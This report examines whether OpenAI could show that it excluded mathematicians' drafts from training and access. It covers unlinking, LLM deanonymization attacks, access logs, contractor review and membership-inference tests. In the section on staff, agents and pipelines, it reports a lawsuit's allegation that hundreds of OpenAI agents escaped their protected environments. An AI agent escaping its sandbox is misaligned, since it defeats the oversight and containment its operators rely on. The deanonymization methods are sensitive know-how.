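Even with 100% recall and 100% precision, the filter would remove Lindqvist's name, her email address and her student's name but keep her mathematics, including her proposal to replace the fixed cutoff with one that shrinks like √(T − t). If that proposal is what makes the proof work, a model can learn it as well from the masked message as from the original.

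This is how OpenAI intends the filter to work. The company said in the announcement that it wants models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals". A lemma is about the world, so by that standard removing one would be a mistake. The "secret" category wouldn't cover a lemma either, because it is for passwords and keys, not unpublished theorems.

A mathematician and a patient therefore need different things from de-identification. A patient who describes an illness mainly wants to stay anonymous. A mathematician with an unpublished idea might be happy to have their name on it, but would be harmed if someone else used it first. Removing the name doesn't prevent that harm, and it removes the evidence of whose idea it was.

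The word "de-identified" in OpenAI's statement gives Buckmaster and Alpöge no reassurance about their drafts, because a draft with the identifying details masked could still contain their whole argument.

### How protecting the user gets in the way of proof

Unlinking creates a further problem for a user who wants to know what happened to a conversation. The argument runs as follows:

1. To withdraw a user's conversation from a training dataset, or to certify that it is absent, the company has to be able to find it if it is there.
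2. The dependable way to find all of a user's records is through an account number or other code attached to each one.
3. Unlinking removes that code before training.
4. The company has promised not to restore the connection.
5. The company therefore cannot withdraw the user's conversations or certify that they are absent.

The promise is part of OpenAI's current terms. In OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, the company promises to keep de-identified information in that form and "not attempt to reidentify the information, unless required by law". OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June, has the same wording. The commitment is at least three years old. In OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the company promised to keep such information "in anonymous or de-identified form", but the 2026 versions omit the word "anonymous".

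Under both of its 2026 policies, OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account, or has legal or security reasons to keep them. OpenAI gives the same exception on its help page about consumer data.

The current terms are less explicit about users who opt out of training but delete nothing. OpenAI promises only to leave out "new conversations". *Data controls in ChatGPT* adds that turning off training does not delete saved chats, but does not explain what happens to copies already unlinked from the account. Deleting a chat does not remove those copies, so opting out almost certainly doesn't either. OpenAI was clearer in an older confirmation email, quoted by the technology site Beebom, which described an opt-out as "forward looking" and said that it did not apply to content the company had already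 disassociated from the account.

If OpenAI unlinked any of Thom's conversations before he opted out on 29 June, they could still be in its training data, and deleting them from his account now would not remove them from that data. OpenAI keeps a record of each deletion request so that it can verify that it complied. This record could show that the company deleted the copy in the account, but not what happened to the unlinked copy.

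The argument has two weak points. A company that can point to an earlier opt-out or data freeze does not need to search the training data, so the conflict arises only for conversations that the company was allowed to use and that are old enough to be in the data. A user who still has the text of a conversation can also search for that text without needing the account number.

The conflict is also relevant to what OpenAI could have checked before it answered the mathematicians. Checking Thom's account would have shown his settings and which conversations were eligible for training. If unlinking works as OpenAI describes, the account would not have shown which of those conversations were in a particular dataset. For the conversations before 29 June, a sound denial would have needed another basis, such as a freeze date, a search of the data or a record of which conversations the company had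 selected.

### Recognising an author without a name

After de-identification, users can no longer trace their conversations, and how much privacy they gain in return is uncertain. Language models have become good at identifying the author of a text even after the names are removed. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in several ways in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

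In one experiment, researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts as a profile, and the researchers removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It identified 226 (67%) correctly, named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to guess in most of the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

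However, people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, and the researchers warn that their profiles are much easier to identify than most. A forum history may also contain years of comments. If unlinking separates a user's conversations from one another as well as from the account, each conversation reveals less.

A second experiment is closer to the situation of chatbot users. Anthropic had published 125 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI asked scientists how they used AI in their research. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past work. The agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. The real number is uncertain because they had no list of the true names and had to check each match by hand. An earlier attack by Li on the same interviews identified six of 24 scientists by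 matching their project descriptions to published papers.

Lermen and colleagues also built a method for searching large collections of profiles. One language model extracts revealing details from a person's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, another model compares the best candidates, and a final step estimates how confident the match is. When they linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and accepted only one wrong match in a hundred, the method found 45.1% of the true matches. An older technique, developed for film ratings, found 0.1%. Without the step in which a model compares candidates, the new method found 4.4%. It did far worse when the texts contained fewer identifying details. At the same precision, it found only 2.8% of the true matches for Reddit users who posted in different film communities.

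Conversations about research mathematics are probably closer to the interviews than to the film discussions. Few people could have written a detailed extension of Kun and Thom's method for non-sofic groups, and their published papers would help an agent choose among them. Someone who knows the field might still recognize the author of such a conversation after the names are masked.

If an outsider can identify a conversation's author for a few dollars, the company probably could too, at least when the conversation is distinctive. The company would then be relying on its promise not to identify users, rather than on a technical barrier, to protect them. The promise is still worth keeping, because trying to identify everyone in the dataset to find one person would expose all the others. The search also could not certify that the person's conversations were excluded, because an agent that found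 nothing might have failed to recognise the author.

### Ways of finding a record again

A company could prepare for later questions from users by keeping a way to link each record to its user, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. One option is to give each conversation a random code before training and have an outside trustee, such as an auditor, hold the table that matches codes to accounts. If a user asks, the trustee looks up the codes for that user's conversations, and the company searches for those codes. This would find conversations that the user had forgotten or deleted, and the company could then withdraw them from future training.

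However, the records can be linked to users for as long as the table exists, so they are only pseudonymised. A thief could use the table to identify users, and a court could order the trustee to open it. Dividing the key among several trustees would make theft harder, but a court could still order all of them to cooperate.

Alternatively, the user's device could create and keep a random tag for each conversation, and the company could store the tag with the record when it deletes the account number. The user could later ask about a conversation by presenting its tag. No central table exists, and a user who never asks reveals nothing. But the company receives the tag and the account number together when the conversation arrives, so the user has to trust it not to save the pair. Anyone who obtains the device could also find out what its owner wrote. Each conversation needs its own tag because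 a shared one would connect all of a user's records, and linking a medical question to a lemma, for example, makes both easier to trace.

Tags and sealed keys are better at proving presence than absence. If the company removes the code from a record, by accident or on purpose, a search for the code finds nothing even though the text is still there. The company would also have to copy the code onto every summary or exercise it made from the conversation.

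A simpler mark could stay in the user's account, such as a note that on 3 June the company selected the conversation for training. Because the mark would not point to any record in the training data, it would reveal very little, but it also could not help the company find the text and remove it. The lack of a mark would be evidence of exclusion only if the company marked every conversation it selected.

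None of these methods helps with conversations that a company has already unlinked from their users without leaving a code or mark. The only option left is to search by content. The user supplies the draft, and the company or an outside inspector searches the training data for its most distinctive passages, ignoring any names that the filter would have masked. Unusual notation, an intermediate estimate or even a mistake may be more useful to search for than the main theorem, which other people might have stated in similar words.

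A content search also creates privacy risks. If it finds a match, the company learns who wrote the unlinked record, and the rest of that record may include information the user did not submit for the search. Identifying the author at their own request is easier to defend than doing so unasked, but OpenAI's promise contains no exception for such requests. An outside inspector who reported only "found" or "not found" would reduce the exposure. The user would also need an assurance that the company would not train on the text they submitted.

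Other people could misuse the search too. An employer might submit a confidential memo to find out whether an employee had pasted it into ChatGPT, and a rival might submit a guessed lemma to learn whether someone else had already found it. The inspector would therefore have to check that the person asking wrote the text, most easily by looking at the original conversation in that person's account.

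That requirement puts people who deleted their conversations at a disadvantage. OpenAI lets users of personal accounts export their chats, which gives them an exact text to search for. But someone who deleted a chat without exporting it may have lost the only copy they could submit, while an unlinked copy survives in the company's data.

A search can also miss derived material, because even methods that find near-duplicates may not recognise an exercise based on the same idea as a user's conversation. Finding no match is therefore much better evidence that the conversation itself was excluded than that everything derived from it was.

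Content search has an advantage in the two disputes because it requires no advance preparation. The mathematicians would also give up relatively little privacy, since each has already said publicly what he was using OpenAI's products for. Buckmaster could submit steps from his early drafts that he and Alpöge left out of their papers, and Thom could submit passages from his chats that go beyond his published work with Kun.

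## Who and what could read the conversations

Searching the training data for a draft would not show Buckmaster whether anyone at OpenAI had read it. The company separately denied on 8 September that its researchers or agents had read it. Evidence for such a denial comes mainly from access records, which show who could open the stored conversations and who did.

### What a claim of "no access" needs

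To show that nobody read a conversation, a company needs four things:

1. a list of every store that holds a copy, including backups, exports and copies on other companies' systems
2. rules for each store on which people and programs may read it
3. logs that record every reading, with the reader, the time and the file
4. a check, preferably by an outsider, that the logs are complete and that nobody has altered them

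Alteration is easier to detect than incompleteness. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The company can compute a code for each log entry *e*ᵢ from the entry itself and the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

If someone changes or removes an old entry, every later code changes. An outsider who receives the latest code each evening can therefore detect any later tampering with that day's entries. But the codes can't reveal that a person or program read a conversation if the system never logged the access.

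To test for missing entries, an auditor can open files and check whether the log recorded each read. If a fraction *p* of reads leave no entry, the chance that *n* random test reads all appear is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 300 out of 300 appear, the auditor can be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%. This result applies only to the access routes the auditor tested, so a test of opening files in place doesn't cover an engineer who restores a backup to another machine and reads it there.

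A missing log entry may prove little, mainly because copies of the conversations can exist outside the logged stores. Let *r* be the probability that a reading, if it happened, left an entry in the logs that the company searched. Finding no entry multiplies the odds that the reading happened by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.99, the odds fall by a factor of 100. If half of the likely readings would be of exported copies that no log covers, *r* is at most 0.5, and finding no entry at best halves the odds.

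According to its help page about consumer data, OpenAI stores user content on its own systems and those of its service providers, and may send providers "select portions" for annotation. OpenAI also writes that "we monitor and log all access to user content", but does not say whether the logs cover the providers' copies or how long it keeps the logs. Lawsuits can add more copies and readers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), a court order requiring it to keep consumer chats indefinitely was in force until 26 September 2025, and the newspaper has also demanded 20 million conversations.

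Even in the logged stores, when someone opens an unlinked conversation, the log can record the reader and the file but not the user. A search of the log for Thom's account would find nothing, even if a contractor had read one of his unlinked chats.

### Staff, agents and pipelines

OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to open users' content for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, providing support and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models. Opting out of training prevents only the last use. OpenAI's denial that it accessed specific user data "in order to solve this problem" therefore does not rule out that an employee opened a conversation for another permitted purpose.

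For the two disputes, the most useful records would show which members of the mathematics team had permission to open conversations, and whether any of them did so before the proofs were finished. Even complete access records would not show ideas that spread by word of mouth, which is how OpenAI's researchers heard the rumour that prompted the Navier–Stokes run.

With AI agents, permissions can be stronger evidence than logs. If the computers on which the agents ran had no connection to the stores of conversations, the agents could not have read them, and nobody needs to search the logs for individual instances. A check would have to establish everything that OpenAI's agents could reach between 1 and 5 September. The intended settings are not enough to show this, because agents do not always stay within them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of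 the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July and that the company found out only days later. A record of the network connections the agents actually made would therefore be better evidence than a description of the design. No public evidence suggests that agents reached users' conversations in either mathematician's case.

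Data-processing pipelines, the programs that turn stored conversations into training data, read far more than any person does. Privacy Filter has to read a conversation to mask it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes other steps the company applies to training data, including filtering out unwanted material, removing duplicates and generating synthetic examples. A single such job can read millions of files. If the log records the whole job in one line that names the dataset but not the conversations in it, a search for a particular conversation will find no entry, even though the program read it.

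### Project Lily

The public knows more about outside contractors than about any other readers of the conversations, because Joseph Cox of the technology outlet 404 Media published an investigation on 14 September 2026. Cox obtained internal documents and real prompts from OpenAI's Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read users' ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The material included instruction manuals, Slack channels and transcripts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

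Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, summarises the procedure. A contractor reads the user's prompt and writes a short account of what the user seems to want. The contractor then evaluates four responses to the prompt, marking at least three passages in each and explaining what is good or bad about them. The contractor scores each response from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better).

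Most of the criteria concern style. Reviewers look for flattery, condescension, too many emojis, and pretended human experiences. According to Tech Times UK, they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. A contractor doing this work would have little reason to notice that a lemma was new, and probably could not tell. The conversation could still affect a model if OpenAI uses the scores to train a reward model.

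Contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI first ran the text through Privacy Filter, which misses more in short conversations because they provide little context.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers also saw, above the prompt, a summary of the user's "memories", the notes that ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where they might live. If the user is a specialist, this could undo much of the masking. For example, few people work on blowup in fluid equations and live in New York. The summary can also show reviewers information from chats they were not sent, so a list of the conversations selected for review would understate what they could have seen.

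404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. Constantin reports that the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. A copy of OpenAI's consumer data page from June 2026 already had a section headed "Authorized human access to content", so Miranda's claim that OpenAI had never explicitly told users that people read their conversations is too strong. Still, a user would have had to find that page and realise that "trusted service providers" included hundreds of people rating chats.

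Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The case might reveal how OpenAI selects conversations for review, which would be more useful to the mathematicians than a ruling on whether users consented.

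Project Lily is limited evidence in the mathematicians' disputes. It shows that OpenAI has people outside the company read conversations from personal accounts, in copies with the usernames removed. It does not show that anyone read Buckmaster's, Alpöge's or Thom's data. The reporting concerns ChatGPT, which Thom used, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex. The reporting also does not connect the contractors with the mathematics team, and a contractor who had read a draft would still have needed some way to pass the idea on.

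### What the companies publish and what outsiders can check

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human reviewers, as OpenAI does, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. The companies differ in the conditions they set and how long they keep the data. The retention periods below for Anthropic and Google come from their 2025 consumer terms.

| Company | Human review to improve models | How long it keeps personal chats |
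|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | Deleted chats up to 30 days, with exceptions; temporary chats up to 30 days; no fixed period for training data |
| Anthropic | If the user has switched the setting on; account identifiers removed first | Up to five years if the user allows training; 30 days otherwise |
| Google | Some saved chats | Reviewed chats up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals |

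Google can keep reviewed chats after a user deletes them because it stores them separately from the user's account, and OpenAI similarly keeps unlinked copies. For training data, OpenAI promises only to keep information for as long as "reasonably necessary" and to review the need periodically. Long or open-ended retention makes access harder to rule out because the company must keep its access logs for as long as the data. If it keeps a conversation for five years but its access logs for one, an empty log can rule out access only during the last year.

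Anthropic also developed a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024, to study conversations without having analysts read them. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, so analysts see only broad patterns, such as how many people ask for help with web development. This protects privacy well, but it also lets a conversation pass through a language model without any person opening it. Searching Clio's reports would not help find a mathematician's draft, because the system is designed to leave out ideas that only one user discussed.

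Outsiders can check little of this. They can compare versions of a company's terms, as with the June version of OpenAI's page, and users can see their own account settings. They cannot see the access logs, count the people with permission to read conversations, or confirm that a deleted chat is gone from the backups. Leaks like Project Lily occasionally reveal part of the system. Otherwise, independent confirmation has to come from people to whom the company or a court gives access, such as the outside assessors who now work inside some laboratories.

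A user could test whether a person or program had opened a conversation by putting a unique web link in it and watching for visits. A visit would suggest that one had, although the chatbot itself might have followed the link. A lack of visits would be almost no evidence that the conversation went unread, because a reader might not click the link, and Privacy Filter is designed to mask private web addresses before reviewers see them.

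### From "nobody looked" to "not trained on"

Even proof that no person read a conversation would not show that it was excluded from training, because people read only a tiny part of what users write. Suppose that 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, or 250,000 a week. Cox says ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each of them had one conversation a week, the contractors would read about one in 3,600. Nearly all conversations would go unread, including nearly all of those that OpenAI trained on.

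A training pipeline can use conversations without anyone reading them, and employees may see only the totals it produces. If Sellke checked only whether anyone had opened Thom's conversations, he had grounds to say that no one had accessed them, but not that they were excluded from training.

Evidence that somebody read a conversation would not show whether it was used for training. A support worker might open it to investigate a fault, and a contractor might rate the model's replies for an evaluation that never becomes training data.

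Access logs could help show whether a conversation was used in training if they listed the individual conversations that each program read. A conversation missing from a complete list could not have entered the training pipeline from the logged store. But a listed conversation might still not have been used, because the pipeline could have discarded it as a duplicate or as poor-quality text before training.

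## Testing a finished model for a particular text

The company controls its access logs and lists of selected conversations, but anyone who can query a finished model can measure how it responds to a text. If training on a draft leaves a recognisable trace, such a test could show whether the draft was in the training data without anyone opening the company's files. Buckmaster and Thom could not have run the test alone when the results came out, because both results came from models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could have run it or let an outsider do so.

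### A choice between two hypotheses

Membership inference is a statistical test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe it as a choice between two hypotheses about a model *f* and a text *x*. Suppose that a company has collected a dataset containing *x*, and tosses a coin before training to decide whether to take *x* out. The hypotheses are:

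- H₀: the company trained *f* without *x*
- H₁: the company trained *f* with *x*

The tester sees only the finished model and has to work out how the coin fell.

The obvious clue is the model's loss on *x*, which is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests H₁. But some texts have a low loss in any model, such as a software licence, which exists in thousands of near copies. A page of unusual mathematics may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. The tester therefore needs to know what the loss on this particular text would have been without training on it.

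The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimates this by training extra models, called reference models:

1. Draw a random dataset of the same kind as the company's.
2. Train one reference model on that dataset with *x* and another without it.
3. Measure the probability *p* that each model gives to the right answer on *x*, and rescale it as φ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
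4. Repeat these steps many times, then calculate the mean and variance of φ for the models trained with *x* (μ₁, σ₁²) and for those trained without it (μ₀, σ₀²).
5. Measure φ for the company's model and calculate

Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²),

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. A large Λ favours inclusion. Carlini and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers, for which *p* is the probability of the correct label. For a language model, a tester can use the loss on the text.

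Suppose that the score φ averages 2.0 for models trained without a certain draft and 2.4 for models trained with it, and that both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the company's model scores 2.6, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 2.7. Someone who had put the probability of inclusion at 10% should raise it to 23%, which is still far from proof. The two distributions overlap too much for a single score to show reliably whether the draft was included.

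### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often rate such a test by its accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on an equal mix of included and excluded texts. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses for everyone else, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the second is useless, while the first completely exposes the users it identifies.

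A real test can be right more often than not and still fail to identify training data reliably. On one image classifier, a simple rule that treated a low loss as a sign that an image was in the training data was 60% accurate. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were in the training data, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% the rule detected no training images.

The same rule made no mistakes on the 1% of images with the highest loss, all of which were absent from the training data. The classifier had learned to label all its training images correctly, so an image with a very high loss had to be new. A company generally can't use this test to show that a text was excluded from a large language model's training data. Such a model typically trains on most texts only once, which lowers their loss far too little for a high loss to rule a text out.

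Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen included text scores higher than a randomly chosen excluded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over all false positive rates, including those too high to be useful. If a company excluded 10,000 users' chats and each user ran a test with a 1% false positive rate, about 100 would wrongly conclude that the company had trained on their chats. For a decision about one person's draft, the relevant figure is therefore the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

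### The missing models trained without the text

Anyone who accuses a company on the basis of such a test has to show that its false positive rate is low. Zhang and colleagues argue that for a commercial model, nobody can do this. If *T* is the test score and *S* the range of scores that counts as positive, the rate is

Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*], where *f* is trained on *D* ∖ {*x*}.

The probability is taken over models trained without *x*, and an outsider has none of these. The outsider does not know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and even with that knowledge could not afford to train a large model repeatedly.

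Testers have tried several substitutes, including running the test on texts written after the model's data was collected, which the model cannot have trained on. But newer texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so a difference in loss may be unrelated to training. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but this works only for texts from around that date, and published cutoff dates are not always accurate.

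A third substitute is to compare a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained without any text from the books would still favour the version with "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries use that name.

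This last objection is weaker for a private conversation, because nobody else can read or quote it. Buckmaster could compare drafts he gave to Codex with drafts he never uploaded, provided the model's training data predated the Euler papers. But the two groups would have to be alike, and people do not choose at random what to upload. A mathematician might upload mostly the arguments that need repair, so a difference in loss could reflect the quality of the drafts.

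OpenAI is better placed than an outsider to test its models for a particular text because it knows its training data and procedure. Its main obstacle is the cost of retraining, which it could reduce by repeating only the stage of training that used conversations.

### How well the strongest tests do

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) shows what a tester could achieve with almost the right comparison model. The experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The researchers took 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair by coin toss. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same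 order, apart from the replaced passages, so it could stand in for a model trained without the chosen documents.

After a single exposure, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not trained on before. The average difference was about 2% per token. But the gains varied so much between documents that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A score that allowed for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%.

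Detection rates also depended on the kind of document. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind, the plain score detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of research papers. The adjusted score detected 12.5% of the papers, which are more like a mathematician's draft than the short posts are.

Repetition made detection much easier. The detection rate was 6% for papers that appeared once, 14% for those that appeared twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. Later training weakened the effect of earlier documents. Those inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The subsequent training that turns a model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect but changed which documents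 were detectable.

Other strong tests have reached similar limits. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion weights to run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. Under ordinary conditions, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as part of one model's training data, 287 were not in it. For many texts, the verdict could change with the order of the training data.

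In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests that need less computation on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They matched the included and excluded texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality, so that a test could not succeed just by detecting older or better writing. The best average AUC was 0.68. Detection improved up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect size alone to make the largest models easy to test.

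Their results for conversations and mathematics are the most relevant to the two disputes. On real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, the tests averaged an AUC of 0.60 when the model had trained on them as examples to imitate. The average was 0.50, no better than guessing, on a related set used to teach the model which answers people prefer. Exercises from purpose-built mathematics datasets were much easier to detect, with an AUC of up to 0.90 for the better tests, but the AUC was only 0.61 for mathematical discussions from a web forum. If a company turned a user's lemma into a standard exercise, the exercise might be easy to detect, but the user would not have the text needed to test for it.

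Tests work somewhat better on texts used in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826. On one dataset, its test detected 19.8% of the included texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A conversation used late in training may be easier to detect than one used in pretraining, but at that rate the test would still miss about four in five included conversations.

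### Drafts that resemble the training data

A test may also wrongly flag a text because it resembles one in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, took images that a test had flagged as training data and searched a separate collection for the most similar ones. The classifier had not trained on any of these neighbours, but the tests often flagged them too. For one classifier, a test called the likelihood-ratio attack had a false positive rate of 0.034% on ordinary images and a rate 32 times higher on the neighbours. Another test's false positive rate was more than 1,800 times higher on the neighbours than on ordinary images.

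Rezaei and Liu imagine the consequences in court. An investigator presents private records that a company supposedly trained on, and evidence that the test is rarely wrong. The company responds with similar records that it cannot have used, and the test flags those too. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can detect that a model has learned a group of similar items, but cannot reliably identify which member of the group was in the training data. A model's owner may also have a formal way to rebut the claim.

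Something similar happens in language models. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, most of the inserted text came from research papers, and the model also assigned higher probability to papers that had never been inserted. The log-probability of those papers rose by 0.042 per token, and inserting a paper raised its own by a further 0.023. When the researchers compared groups of 13 papers they had not inserted with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

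This is a serious problem when two teams work on the same question. A model trained on the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would probably assign a higher probability to Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, which use the same method and much of the same notation. So would a model trained on another group's notes about blowup. To separate these explanations, a tester would need comparable drafts that were certainly not in the data, and few people have written any. Thom's conversations raise the same problem because they extend his published work with Kun.

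### Why a negative result means so little

A company that wants to prove exclusion has to rely on a negative result, which is much weaker evidence if the test has a low detection rate.

Suppose that the probability of inclusion before the test is 10%, the detection rate is 5% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. Of 100,000 such cases, 10,000 are inclusions and the test misses 9,500 of them. It correctly gives a negative result in 89,910 of the other 90,000. After a negative result, the probability of inclusion is

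9,500 / (9,500 + 89,910) ≈ 9.6%.

The negative result has hardly changed the probability of inclusion, although a positive result would have raised it to 85%. In general, a negative result multiplies the odds of inclusion by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*), where *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false positive rate. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% would require a detection rate of about 91%.

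The next table applies the same calculation to the measured rates, again starting from 10%.

| Test | Detection rate | False positive rate | Inclusion after a positive | Inclusion after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 0.1% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Banaei and colleagues, text seen once, plain score | 3.8% | 1% | 30% | 9.7% |
| Banaei and colleagues, text seen once, adjusted score | 8.8% | 1% | 49% | 9.3% |
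| Banaei and colleagues, paper seen eight times | 79% | 1% | 90% | 2.3% |

A company could therefore run a respectable test on a user's draft, truthfully report that it found no sign of training, and yet tell the user almost nothing. The result would be informative only if the company also reported how often the same test detects similar texts known to be in the training data.

Testing many texts together is more promising. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate. If the probability that a model was trained on the collection was 10% before the test, a negative result would lower it to about 2.3%. Buckmaster and Alpöge have most of a year's drafts, which might be enough.

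However, the test requires a comparable, never-uploaded draft for each uploaded one, and a reference model very close to the one under test. If the reference is a second model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order, the test needs 14 pairs of drafts instead of 13. If the reference is the published version from before that stage of training, it needs 87. Only OpenAI could supply a close reference for its own model. The test also looks for an average effect across the collection, so it could easily miss training on just one of the 13 drafts, even if that draft contained the decisive idea.

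### Canaries and watermarks

A user can avoid the need for models trained without the text by adding a canary, a random string that a model can later be tested for. Before sharing the text, the user picks a string *x* uniformly at random from a list *X* and adds it to the text. After training, a tester calculates the model's loss on every string in *X* and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

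If the model has had no contact with *x*, directly or through other texts, the planted string is no more likely than any other to come first. As Zhang and colleagues prove, the probability that it lands among the top *k* is at most

*k* / |*X*|,

where |*X*| is the number of strings on the list. The proof fixes the model and considers the random choice of string. However strange the model is, at most *k* strings can be in its top *k*, so the chance of having picked one of them is at most *k*/|*X*|. If the planted string ranks first among 1,000, *p* = 0.001. The tester does not need to train a single extra model.

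The user has to record the list and the choice beforehand, or a sceptic could say that they picked the string to suit the result. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for all 1,000 strings, which a chatbot does not show its users. Finally, the canary has to remain intact through the company's processing. A random string of letters and digits looks much like a password or an account number, so OpenAI's Privacy Filter might well mask it.

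A mathematician could instead hide the randomness in ordinary choices of notation. Tossing a coin to choose between *C* and *K* for a constant, and again for each of nine similar choices, would give 1,024 equally likely versions of a draft. A filter would be unlikely to change such ordinary notation. But ten letters appearing once in the training data would leave only a faint signal, so the true version would probably not rank first even if the company had trained on it.

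*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes more elaborately disguised canaries that readers and automated scanners do not notice. It reports an AUC above 0.86 even after someone has paraphrased the whole text, so the method could help detect derived inclusion. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) addresses a related case by looking for traces of canaries in a trained model's synthetic text. Its standard canaries appeared 12 times each in the training data, far more often than a string in one conversation would.

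Watermarks spread a similar signal through a whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the writer's software slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also uses more green words than expected, which a tester with the key can count. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One user's conversations would be a far smaller share of a large model's data, but a company that watermarked all its chatbot's replies might be able to tell whether a later model had learned from them.

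### Canaries that make a negative result informative

Canaries can also be used to measure the detection rate on the model in question, which ordinary tests don't provide. An auditor could write many artificial conversations, each with its own canary, and have the company process and train on a random half of them in the same way as real conversations. The auditor would withhold the other half. Testing the finished model on both halves gives the detection rate and the false positive rate directly.

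Suppose that the test detects 95% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a user's conversation has an equally detectable canary, and the probability of inclusion was 50% beforehand, a negative result lowers it to

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%.

This is evidence of exclusion but not proof, and its strength depends on how precisely the auditor knows the detection rate. If the auditor got the 95% figure by detecting 95 of 100 canaries, the true rate could plausibly be 89%, and the probability that the text was in the training data would be 10% after a negative result.

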